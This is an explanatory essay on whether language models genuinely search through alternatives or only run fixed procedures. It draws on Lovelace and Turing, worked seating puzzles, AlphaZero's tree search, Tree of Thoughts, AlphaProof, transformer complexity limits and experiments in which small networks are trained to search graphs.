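# Whether AI systems can reason through a cascade of alternative possibilities or only execute prescribed procedures

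## What separates following a procedure from reasoning through alternatives?

Language models, the text-writing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now solve problems that people can solve only by reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts how, in May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Researchers disagree about how the models do this. Some think they consider alternatives, work out where each would lead and abandon the ones that fail. Others think they replay procedures and patterns from their training, and that any appearance of deliberation comes from the human writing they learned from.

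Following a procedure and reasoning through alternatives are easy to tell apart in simple cases. Someone who adds two long numbers column by column is following a procedure, because the method determines every step. Someone who has to seat feuding relatives at a wedding tries an arrangement, notices that an uncle is beside the wrong cousin, and goes back to move one of them. Computer scientists call this search. A search generates alternatives, follows their consequences, and keeps or drops them by some test. When an alternative fails, returning to an earlier choice to try another is called backtracking.

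### An objection from 1843

The dispute is older than the electronic computer. In 1840 Charles Babbage lectured in Turin on the Analytical Engine, his design for a general-purpose mechanical calculator. The Italian engineer Luigi Menabrea described it in French in 1842, and in 1843 Ada Lovelace published an English translation, *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq*, with long notes of her own. In one note she warned against exaggerated ideas of the machine, writing that it has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

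The engine in those notes is less rigid than the remark suggests. Lovelace worked out how it would compute the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions, and at one point in the calculation the engine takes one of two courses depending on whether a subtraction gives zero. So it could change course based on a result, but only at points that a person had foreseen.

Alan Turing (1950) gave the best-known reply to Lovelace's objection. He wrote that she had no evidence that machines could originate anything, but that this was different from evidence that they could not. He also answered two variants of the objection. The first is that a machine never does anything "really new", and he replied that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow from teaching or from well-known general principles. The second is that a machine never takes us by surprise, and he replied that machines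 frequently surprised him. He thought people who deny this assume that a mind that learns a fact immediately knows all its consequences, and so they see no merit in merely working them out.

Turing's point about surprise is the weaker answer to Lovelace, because she did not write about surprise and even a pocket calculator can surprise its user. His discussion of learning machines, later in the paper, bears more directly on alternatives. At every stage of a logical argument, the rules permit many sound next steps, and the choice among them separates "a brilliant and a footling reasoner". A teacher may supply some principles for choosing, and the machine may arrive at others by generalising from experience. Lovelace's phrase "whatever we know how to order it to perform" describes such a machine poorly, since the teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

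### Why "it only executes instructions" settles nothing

Turing also gave a small example of search, which is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A program can start at 51 and count upwards until, on its thirty-first attempt, it reaches 81, whose digits add up to 9, and 9 squared is 81. A better program would test only squares, since the answer must be one. That leaves seven candidates, and the second of them works.

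Both programs search, since they generate candidates and test them, but they are also procedures at the level of code. They take the next candidate, add up its digits, square the sum, compare the result with the candidate, and repeat if the two numbers differ. These instructions are as fixed as those in a program for column addition. Every computer program only executes instructions, so that fact can't be used to distinguish programs that search from those that don't.

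*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) uses the term Redescription Fallacy for the mistake of describing a system in humble terms, such as statistics, linear algebra or next-word prediction, and concluding from this that it must lack some higher capacity. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. The argument also needs evidence that nothing fitting the humble description could have the capacity.

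*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) borrows a three-level scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr. The computational level concerns the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps it uses to solve it, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps. Search belongs to the algorithmic level, so finding it means looking for states that represent different possibilities and a step that decides between them. In a hand-written program, one can read these off the source code, but nobody wrote the algorithm of a language model. *Understanding Large Language Models* points out that engineers know the machinery very well, but that billions of automatically tuned numbers make it hard to recover the procedure that runs on it.

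*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) argues that the usual definitions of reasoning do not fit what language models compute, and proposes to describe the models as implicit Markov kernels. A Markov kernel is a rule that takes the present state, here the text so far, and assigns a probability to each possible next state. This description may well be accurate, but it does not rule out search. A program that writes each of its trials on a page and reads the page before its next move is searching, and it is also a Markov kernel, one whose probabilities are all zero or one. The paper's objection has more force against the word "reasoning" than against "search", because "reasoning" has a much longer history in philosophy and psychology.

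### A seating puzzle

Three people, A, B and C, take seats 1 to 3, and C may not take seat 3. Two of the six possible arrangements put C in seat 3, which leaves four: A1 B3 C2, A2 B3 C1, A3 B1 C2 and A3 B2 C1.

One standard way to find a valid arrangement is depth-first search. As Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, describe it for puzzles of this type, the search fills one place at a time, tries the remaining values in their stated order, backs up when none fits, and stops at the first complete solution. If it takes the people in name order, it goes like this:

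1. A takes seat 1.
2. B takes seat 2, the lowest free seat.
3. Only seat 3 is left, and C may not sit there.
4. The search backs up to B and moves B to seat 3.
5. C takes seat 2, which completes the arrangement A1 B3 C2.

A search can also start with the person with the fewest permitted seats. Here that is C, who takes seat 1. A then takes seat 2 and B takes seat 3. This search reaches a different valid answer without hitting a dead end.

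As long as nothing goes wrong, a search and a fixed procedure can look identical from outside. For example, a fixed recipe could give C the lowest seat that C may take, then put A and B in the remaining seats in name order. This recipe compares nothing, yet it produces A2 B3 C1 by the same moves in the same order as the search.

If B is also barred from seat 3, the recipe still puts B there and gives a wrong answer. The rule of seating the most constrained people first still works, putting B in seat 1, C in seat 2 and A in seat 3. If A is then barred from seat 2, everyone has two permitted seats, so the rule no longer determines whom to seat first. If name order breaks the tie, A takes seat 1, B takes seat 2, and C has no permitted seat left. A system that has only the rule gets stuck here or gives a wrong answer. A search goes back to B, whose other permitted seat is taken, and then to A.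 It moves A to seat 3 and finishes with B in seat 1 and C in seat 2. A system's behavior after a failure is therefore much better evidence of search than a correct answer.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) formalizes this distinction. Starting from a problem x, a system moves through states s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁) and so on, and halts at the first step k for which a test H(x, sₖ) equals 1. The paper defines a process as a search if the intermediate states determine both which step comes next and when the system stops. A procedure that always applies the same three operations in the same order does not meet this condition.

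The condition is a useful minimum, but procedures that never consider alternatives can also meet it. One textbook method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers halves a number when it is even, subtracts the smaller from the larger when both are odd, and stops when the two are equal (with some bookkeeping for shared factors of two). The intermediate numbers determine each next step and the stopping point, but there is never more than one option at any step. Search also requires at least one state with more than one possible continuation, and a test that decides which to keep. In the seating puzzle, the state in which A has seat 1 allows both B2 and B3, and the failure of B2 leads to B3.

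### How a language model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. GPT-4, for example, splits "metaphysics" into three tokens, "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner). Each run of the network from input to output, called a forward pass, gives a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

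Developers first train a network to predict each next token in a vast body of writing, which produces a base model. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, stress that this training aims at plausible text, whether or not the text is correct. Because textbooks print wrong answers to explain them, a base model given a multiple-choice question may continue with a wrong answer and an explanation of the mistake. That output still meets the standard the model was trained on.

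Further training can reward correct answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with a known result or code that either runs or fails, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. Developers use this method heavily for reasoning models, which write a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers discovered in 2022 that models did better on logic and mathematics when a prompt asked for such steps, and since OpenAI's o1 in 2024 developers have trained models to write them unasked.

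A model could search through alternatives inside a forward pass, in numbers that no reader sees, or across the text it writes, where it can write down an attempt, reread it and note that it fails. Researchers disagree about how much the written text contributes to the reasoning, and two methods let them examine the network itself. A probe is a simple classifier that tests whether the network's internal state contains some piece of information, such as the answer to a sum. A causal intervention changes that state, for example by replacing some of its numbers with those from a run on another problem, to see whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts.

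### Four ways to get the right answer

A model that solves the seating puzzle may have retrieved the answer, or something close to it, from its training data. The philosopher Ned Block imagined the extreme case in 1981, a machine now called Blockhead that looks up its replies in a store where people have already put a good reply to every possible question. Millière and Buckner argue that language models do more than this, but they treat retrieval as the explanation to rule out first, because large networks can memorise enormous amounts of data. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which is between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that the company's model reasons as a human would. Kambhampati's hypothesis is harder to test than the claim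 that a model works like Blockhead, because fewer results could contradict it when a looser match counts as retrieval.

The model may instead have carried out a fixed procedure, like the recipe that begins with C. Or it may have used a heuristic, a rule of thumb for picking a promising option without working out its consequences. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that four base models use heuristics to do short sums. When Llama3-8B completes "226 − 68 =", one unit of the network responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of every answer in that range. Other units respond to other patterns in the numbers. Each unit is crude, but together they single out 158. About 200 such units in each of the middle and late layers, some 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.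 The model was using neither a memorised table nor the column method that children learn. The result covers single forward passes through base models, and Chan and colleagues warn against applying findings from base models to models with further training.

The last possibility is search. The four explanations predict different things once somebody alters the problem:

| Explanation | The problem changes | The problem gets longer | Several answers are right |
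|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The old answer persists, or unfamiliar wording causes failure | Success ends where the training examples end | The answer most common in the training data |
| Fixed procedure | New inputs cause no trouble; a broken assumption causes failure | Work grows predictably, and small slips add up | The same answer each time |
| Heuristic | Success lasts until appearances mislead | Little extra work, more errors | The answer that looks best, even if a check would reject it |
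| Search | New dead ends, then a correct answer | Work may grow explosively and varies with the dead ends | The first answer that the search order reaches |

These are pure cases, and a single system can combine them. A model might identify the type of puzzle from memory, use a heuristic to choose the first trial, and check that trial with a fixed procedure.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains how editing a problem can help distinguish memorised answers from reasoned ones. When a small edit changes the meaning of a question, a model that reasons should change its answer, while one that has memorised the answer should repeat it. When a paraphrase keeps the meaning, a model that reasons should give the same answer, while one relying on memory may fail. But a model following a fixed procedure, such as column addition, would pass both tests as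 easily as one searching through alternatives, so the edits separate retrieval from the other explanations but do little to separate procedure from search.

Retrieval can also show up in subtler ways. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which the 2023 model GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the correct count was 30 but 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often. Counting to 29 is no harder than counting to 30. The frequency of an answer in ordinary text affected a task where it should have had no influence, though GPT-4 need not have stored the particular lists.

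The number of steps a task takes can help distinguish search from a fixed procedure. Three people can sit in a row in 6 orders, and ten people in 3,628,800. A good search skips most of those orders, but how many it can skip depends on the constraints, so two ten-person seating puzzles can take very different amounts of work. Adding two ten-digit numbers, by contrast, takes about the same number of steps whatever the digits are.

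Puzzles with several right answers show the order of a search more directly. If a depth-first search tries the people in name order but the seats from 3 down to 1, it reaches A3 B2 C1 instead of A1 B3 C2. Someone who suspects a search can therefore predict which valid answer a model will give, change the order, and see whether the answer changes. Hou and Tang use their search rules to describe a model's outputs and make no claim about its internal computation. Even if the prediction succeeds, a fixed procedure that reads the seats in the stated order could produce the same change.

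### New to the system and new to the world

Whether novelty shows that a system isn't repeating what it was given depends on what "new" means. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, in *Computer Models of Creativity*, distinguishes two senses. An idea is psychologically new if it is new to whoever has it, even if others had it before, and historically new if nobody had it before. A student who finds a known proof of Pythagoras's theorem without help has an idea that is only psychologically new.

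An answer is new to a language model if neither the answer nor anything close to it was in the training data. This rules out retrieval but not the other three explanations. If an answer is new to the world, that also rules out only retrieval. When a computer multiplies two random twenty-digit numbers, the product is very probably one that nobody has ever written down, even though the computer followed a procedure taught in school. Lovelace noted that the engine could solve a formula nobody had worked out before, provided people knew the series of operations to go through. Conversely, a program can search through alternatives and find an answer that isn't new to people, such as the seating arrangement A1 B3 C2.

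Whether a problem requires reasoning also depends on the solver's experience. Nwadike and colleagues imagine one model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain type and another that has seen ten thousand. The next problem may be equally new to both, but the first model may have to reason through it step by step, while the second can complete a familiar pattern.

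## How do programs search when they are built to?

Some AI systems plainly search, because a programmer wrote the search and anyone can read it in the code.

One of the first programs built to search was the Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw completed in 1956. It proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. It worked backwards from the statement it had to prove, looking for axioms or earlier theorems from which that statement would follow, and then tried to prove whatever was still missing. There were often several ways to work back from a statement, so the search branched, and the program used rules of thumb to limit the branches it explored. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the treatise's second chapter, and for one of them it found a shorter proof than the book's.

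IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched a tree of moves and replies. Chess has too many lines of play for any program to follow them all to the end of the game, so Deep Blue stopped at some depth and scored the positions there with a formula that experts had built by hand. It then worked back up the tree, assuming that each player would choose their best move.

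A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning lets such a program skip much of the work. Suppose White has found a move that guarantees an even game and is now examining a second move. If one reply to the second move wins Black a rook for nothing, White can reject that move without looking at Black's other replies, because Black will choose a reply at least that good. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that the strongest chess programs relied on this kind of search for at least four decades. People wrote both the search and the formula these programs used to judge positions.

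### Monte Carlo tree search

This method did badly at Go. The board allows about 10^170 positions, and decades of work had produced programs that played only at amateur level, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*. The company's AlphaGo program used two neural networks. A policy network gives each possible next move a probability, and a value network estimates who will win. AlphaGo learned first from the games of human experts and then from playing against versions of itself. Its successor AlphaZero, from 2017, skipped the human games and used one network for both jobs. It learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) given only their rules.

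The designers still wrote the search, which is a form of Monte Carlo tree search. To choose a move, the program runs hundreds of simulations, each of which works like this:

1. Starting from the current position, the program goes down the tree, taking the highest-scoring move at each position, until it reaches a position that it has not evaluated before.
2. The network evaluates this position. It gives a probability P for each legal move, and a value between −1 for a certain loss and +1 for a certain win.
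3. The program adds the position to the tree.
4. It goes back along the path, adds one to the visit count of every move on it, and updates each move's Q. This is the average value of the positions that simulations have reached through that move, from the point of view of the player making it.

The score in the first step determines where the search goes. It consists of Q plus a bonus, and Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, make the bonus larger for moves with a high P and smaller for moves that already have many visits. Written out in full, the rule is:

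score = Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + visits to the move)

Here "total visits" covers all the moves from the position, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores.

In a position with 12 visits and c = 1, one move might have Q 0.5, P 0.2 and 10 visits. Its bonus is 0.2 × 3.46 / 11, or about 0.06, so it scores 0.56. Another move has Q 0.4, P 0.7 and 2 visits. Its bonus is 0.7 × 3.46 / 3, or about 0.81, so it scores 1.21 and the search explores it next, despite its slightly lower Q. If that move's Q then falls to 0.2, the search still tries it for a few more simulations. After seven visits it scores 0.56 against 0.57 for the first move, so the search goes back to the first.

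When the simulations run out, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. A bad move can get some visits because the network gave it a high P, but it won't keep getting them unless the program also evaluates the positions that follow as good. This is a soft kind of backtracking, in which the program stops simulating a move without ever ruling it out.

The search makes the program play much better than the network does alone. Silver and colleagues tested this with AlphaGo Zero, an intermediate version that played only Go. The network alone, always playing its most probable move, reached a rating of 3,055 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. With the search, the rating was 5,185. Training also teaches the network to predict the moves the search chooses, so the network can reproduce some of the search's results on its own. Researchers have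 since looked for traces of lookahead in the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of the same type, with its search switched off.

### Move 37

A search can surprise experts even when people wrote every line of it. In March 2016, AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, in Seoul. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was so unconventional that professional commentators first took it for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Lee had thought the program merely calculated probabilities, but he changed his mind when he saw the move. "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," he said.

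Google Arts & Culture quotes Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 the year before, as saying that AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance of a player selecting move 37. Under the selection rule, such a move gets little help from its bonus. With P at 0.0001, c at 1 and 10,000 total visits, the bonus is 0.01 before the first visit and 0.005 after it, so nearly all of the score has to come from Q. The blogger katbailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, also concludes that the move must have had a very high value to make up for its low probability.

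So AlphaGo played the move because its estimate of where the move would lead outweighed the network's prediction that a human would be unlikely to play it. A program that only picked the most likely human move would never have played it, which makes the choice better evidence of search than the commentators' surprise. It's less clear how far ahead AlphaGo had to search, because the value network had learned to evaluate positions and may have rated the move highly after a short line of play or a long one.

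Lee's move 78 in game four was also a one in ten thousand choice, according to Google DeepMind, and it helped him win. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks true invention would take more than move 37, such as inventing a game as deep as Go. AlphaGo did not have to come up with its alternatives, because the rules of Go determine every legal move. Mathematics and planning often have no such fixed set of options, and designers have found a use for language models there.

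### Language models inside a written search

In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) built a search around GPT-4. They traced the idea back to Newell, Shaw and Simon, who had described human problem solving as a search through a tree of partial solutions. One of their tests was the Game of 24, in which a player has to make 24 from four numbers using ordinary arithmetic. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, for example, the player can compute 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24.

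The program asks GPT-4 for possible first equations. It then has GPT-4 rate each one three times as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", depending on whether the remaining numbers can still reach 24. It keeps the five best, asks for possible second equations from each, and so on. GPT-4 proposes and judges the equations, but the researchers wrote the rule for how many to keep.

On 100 fairly hard games, GPT-4 with an ordinary chain of thought solved 4%. The search raised this to 74%. About 60% of the chain-of-thought attempts had already failed after the first equation, and nothing in that set-up made the model go back. When the program kept only one candidate at each step, it still solved 45%, so much of the gain came from comparing options before choosing one and didn't require keeping several. Repeated attempts also helped. GPT-4 solved 49% when it wrote 100 separate chains of thought per game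 and needed only one correct answer among them. These results date from 2023, before reasoning models, and are weak evidence of what current models can do unaided.

For small crosswords, Yao and colleagues used a depth-first search that backtracks whenever GPT-4 rates a position as impossible. The rating is the weak point, because the program abandons a good branch if GPT-4 wrongly rules it out.

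In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Subbarao Kambhampati proposes that a language model suggest plans and an external verifier with a correctness guarantee accept or reject them. In the seating puzzle, the model might suggest A1 B2 C3. A few lines of code would reject this because C may not take seat 3, and the program would return the reason to the model and ask for another plan. The verifier guarantees that any accepted plan is valid, but not that the model will ever suggest a valid one. The paper's claim that language models cannot plan or check their own work predates reasoning models, but the case for an external verifier doesn't depend on that claim.

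In mathematics the verifier can be Lean, a language in which a proof is a piece of code and a compiler checks every step. Proving a statement in Lean resembles a one-player game. The position is the list of statements still to prove, a move is a proof step, and the player wins when the list is empty. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof treats proof in much this way, combining language models with the learning and search methods of AlphaZero. A trained network suggests steps, Lean checks them, and a human-written tree search allocates computation among them. Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

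AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, searches through computer programs. A language model suggests changes to a program that constructs a mathematical object, such as an arrangement of points. An automatic evaluator scores the object, and an evolutionary algorithm uses the programs with good scores as starting points for further changes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) applied it to 67 problems, and it matched or improved on the best known result in a number of them. It suits problems whose answers can be scored numerically. The programs it produces often contain their own search heuristics, specialised for different phases of the work, so the language model wrote some of the searches that run inside the one the designers wrote.

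An unfinished proof has no such number, since a proof either compiles or it doesn't. AlphaProof Nexus, which Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, describe, gets round this by having a language model rank unfinished proofs. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro writes proof sketches in Lean with gaps in them and can call AlphaProof to fill the gaps. A cheaper Gemini model compares seven sketches at a time for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the program turns the rankings into a rating q between 0 and 1. It then chooses which of the 64 best sketches to work on next by a rule close to AlphaZero's:

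score = q + 0.2 · √(total visits) / (1 + visits to the sketch)

P has dropped out, so every sketch with the same number of visits gets the same bonus.

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the system on 353 open problems from an online catalogue of questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators posed. It solved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. One of them, open since 1996, concerns sums of two numbers, the first with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and the second with only those digits in base 4. The question was whether such sums always make up at least some fixed share of the whole numbers, however far one counts, and the system proved that they do not. In one run, Gemini divided the proof into four lemmas (intermediate results), and AlphaProof proved three. Gemini split the fourth, described in its notes as "too monolithic", into smaller lemmas, and after some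 further edits AlphaProof proved them all.

The team then tried simpler versions of the system on the nine solved problems. The most basic one has no ratings, no shared collection of sketches and no AlphaProof. Gemini edits the proof, Lean reports the errors, and Gemini edits again. After each failed session, Gemini writes a note on the lessons for its own later use. This loop also solved all nine. It cost two to five times as much as the full system on two of the problems, but about half as much on most of the others. AlphaProof's tree search on its own solved none. If anything, the comparison favoured the full system, because the team chose the nine problems from those it had solved.

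### Whose search is it?

An obvious objection is that in all these systems the search belongs to the surrounding program and not to the model. In Tree of Thoughts, GPT-4 never chooses to back up. A few lines of ordinary code do that, and GPT-4 answers one short question after another without any need to know that a tree exists. The division of labour looks like this:

| System | Proposes | Checks | Branching rule that people wrote |
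|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Network's move probabilities | Network's value estimates; the rules, once a game ends | Highest Q plus bonus |
| Tree of Thoughts | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Keep the best few, or back up from "impossible" |
| Model with verifier | Language model | External verifier | Ask again after a rejection |
| AlphaProof | Trained network | Lean | Tree search based on AlphaZero's |
| AlphaEvolve | Language model | Scoring program | Build on programs with good scores |
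| AlphaProof Nexus, full | Gemini, with AlphaProof | Lean, plus rankings by a smaller Gemini | Highest rating plus bonus |
| AlphaProof Nexus, basic | Gemini | Lean | None beyond "try again" |

The usual reply is that most of the difficulty lies in picking the few branches worth trying, which the learned part does. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* says that AlphaGo's policy network reduces the number of moves to consider. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that AlphaZero's network controls both the breadth and the depth of the tree. Its probabilities steer the search away from most moves, and its value estimates make it unnecessary to play every line to the end. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, the leading alpha-beta program, examined 70 million. AlphaZero lost none of the 100 games they played. The learned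 part matters at least as much with language models. When Tsoukalas and colleagues put smaller Gemini models into the same basic loop, the models solved none of the nine problems.

The reply shows that these searches would fail without a good model. But a heuristic is enough to pick out promising options, so a model could do this well without ever comparing two alternatives itself. The basic version of AlphaProof Nexus is harder to explain this way. Its loop reports an error and prompts for another edit, but has no rule for whether to repair a lemma, split it or abandon the approach. Gemini makes those choices in the text it writes between error messages.

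## Can a language model search at all, given how it computes?

Gemini made its choices about the Erdős proofs over many tokens, and each token came from a separate forward pass. How much a model can search within one pass depends on how the network computes. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each token in the text has its own list of numbers, called its hidden state, and every layer updates all these lists at once. Attention lets each token's update use information from other tokens. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has 12 layers, so it makes 12 rounds of updates before producing each token, however hard that token is to predict.

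A round can involve a vast amount of arithmetic, but a step that needs another step's result has to happen in a later round. Suppose someone shuffles five cups by swapping two at a time, and the model has to say where each cup ends up. Following the swaps in order takes one round per swap. Combining neighbouring swaps into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on, takes fewer rounds, but the number still grows with the length of the shuffle, while the number of layers stays fixed.

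### What one pass can and cannot do

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, makes this precise. It defines a class of problems called TC0 by the circuits that can solve them. These circuits are networks of AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates, where MAJORITY outputs 1 when at least half of its inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow as a power of the input's length, but the number of layers must stay the same however long the input is. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from their earlier proof that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC0. That almost certainly excludes long cup shuffles and directed graph connectivity, the question of whether a chain of arrows leads from one point to another. Both exclusions assume that TC0 is smaller than certain other classes, as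 complexity theorists generally believe.

This limit concerns inputs of unlimited length and doesn't rule out search within a pass. A network could solve the three-person seating puzzle by checking all six arrangements in parallel, which takes very few rounds. With ten people, the same method would need millions of checks. So one pass can search a modest number of options in parallel, but it can't carry out a long search in which each attempt depends on how the last one failed.

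Writing tokens removes this limit, because each new pass can read what earlier passes wrote. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a transformer gains from writing more before it answers:

| Tokens written, for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Slightly more at best, and still not directed graph connectivity |
| About n | Any task that needs a fixed number of possible states, such as the cup shuffle |
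| About n² | Directed graph connectivity as well |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the class P |

P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time bounded by some fixed power of the input length n. In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a general-purpose computer, at one step per token. If a computer can solve a puzzle only by trying exponentially many arrangements, a transformer that writes out its attempts still has to write exponentially many.

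Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a similar result for circuits. A transformer of fixed depth that writes T tokens can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. They also trained small transformers on four tasks. One task, adding numbers and keeping the remainder, is easy to do in parallel, and a shallow network could learn it. The other three, including a version of the cup shuffle and repeated squaring, seem to need one step after another. Fairly shallow networks succeeded at these three when they wrote out steps, while networks that didn't needed great depth or failed.

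Both papers idealise the transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal let numerical precision grow slowly with the length of the text. For their positive results, they also assume small changes to the standard design and a form of attention that divides its weight evenly among some positions and gives none to the rest. Li and colleagues keep the precision fixed, as real hardware does.

A limit on what transformers can express applies regardless of how they are trained, but a proof that they can express something shows only that suitable weights (the numbers that training adjusts) exist. Training starts from random weights and changes them to reduce errors on examples, so it may settle on a heuristic that works for most of the examples and never find the weights in the proof.

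### Learning to search a graph

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, tested whether transformers can learn to search through training. They gave small transformers a list of arrows between numbered points, a starting point and a goal, and trained them to name the next point on a path to the goal. The same task can take the form of a simple proof. Suppose mammals have fur and are warm-blooded, furry animals shed, and warm-blooded animals can shiver. The next step in proving that a mammal called Alice can shiver is to conclude that she is warm-blooded. It also follows that she has fur, but that only shows that she sheds.

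The training examples made a large difference. In randomly generated graphs, a network usually has to look only one or two steps ahead, and networks trained on such graphs did badly when the goal was further away. The researchers then designed graphs that required looking ahead by many different distances, without patterns that heuristics could exploit. A six-layer network trained on these was nearly perfect on new graphs of up to 41 points. When the training examples required looking at most 12 steps ahead, the network could also look 13 or 14 steps ahead, but no further.

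To find out how the network did it, Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention weights and parts of the input and watched which changes affected the answer. They found that each point's hidden state recorded a set of points reachable from it. Each layer could merge that set with the set of a point at its edge, so the distance covered could double with every layer, from one step to two, then four. This mechanism explained almost all the examples they analysed, and they did not find it when they applied the same method to an untrained network.

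This counts as search because the network follows many branches and selects the one that reaches the goal. The network doesn't backtrack, because it never commits to a branch it would need to abandon.

As the graphs grew, fewer training runs with eight-layer networks learned the task, and making the networks larger did not reliably help. Saparov and colleagues then let the networks write out a depth-first search one move at a time. Three layers were enough in principle, but learning still became harder on larger graphs, and larger networks needed more computation to learn the task. The researchers concluded that standard training would not give future transformers robust search, though they allowed that much larger models might differ. This conclusion extrapolates far beyond the tiny networks they tested.

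Later work has narrowed the conclusion. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) found that success depends on the type of graph. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that a two-layer transformer can carry out depth-first search, including backtracking, and can learn it through training.

Their network writes one point of the graph per token. The first layer copies information from each token to the next, which lets the second layer identify the arrow or move each token belongs to. The second layer has two attention heads, units that here score the possible next points. The forward head gives a high score to every point that an arrow leads to from the current one, and subtracts that score from points already visited. The backtracking head gives a lower score to the point from which the search arrived. With scores of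 2 and 1, for example, an unvisited neighbour gets 2, a visited one gets 0 and the way back gets 1. The network therefore moves to an unvisited neighbour if there is one. Otherwise, the way back has the highest score and the network returns to the previous point.

More layers allow a network to look further ahead before it moves. For any k of at least 3, Ma and Sojoudi constructed a k-layer network that looks ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) steps. That is 2 steps with three layers, 9 with six and 129 with ten. This proves that such networks exist, but their training result covers only the two-layer version.

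They trained that version on a single shape of graph, shuffling the names of its points. The rule it learned works on every graph with the same number of points. In an experiment with 16 points, it eventually chose a correct move in all 64,325 test positions, which came from 300 random graphs. This doesn't contradict the earlier failures, because Ma and Sojoudi fixed the first layer and parts of the second by hand. Their model only had to learn where the two heads should attend, whereas the networks of Saparov and colleagues had to learn everything.

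So a very small transformer can learn to backtrack through the usual method of training. These experiments don't establish whether training on ordinary text would also teach it to backtrack. Both also give the network a complete map of its options, as the rules of Go did for AlphaGo.

### Learning from written searches

Most published solutions leave out the failed attempts. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked what happens when a model's training text includes them. They used Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 in which the target varies. Twelve hand-written programs generated half a million searches, recorded as text with their dead ends and backtracking. Only about 57% of these searches reached the target.

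The researchers trained one small model from scratch on the searches and another on the correct solutions alone. The search-trained model solved 51% of new problems and the other solved 26%, even though the other had seen many more correct solutions. Some of this gain surely comes from having several attempts, since a written search can try many combinations and check each one, while the other model gets a single try. But to use those attempts well, the model must keep track of its position, detect when a line has failed and switch to another. The search-trained model made errors in only 0.8% of its moves between positions, along with about two arithmetic mistakes per search.

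The model's searches did not closely match any one of the twelve programs. Gandhi and colleagues then trained it further on its own successes, or with rewards for correct and short searches. The improved models solved 36% of the previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the twelve programs could solve. This result is hard to explain as the replay of a prescribed procedure, although the training had supplied all the basic moves.

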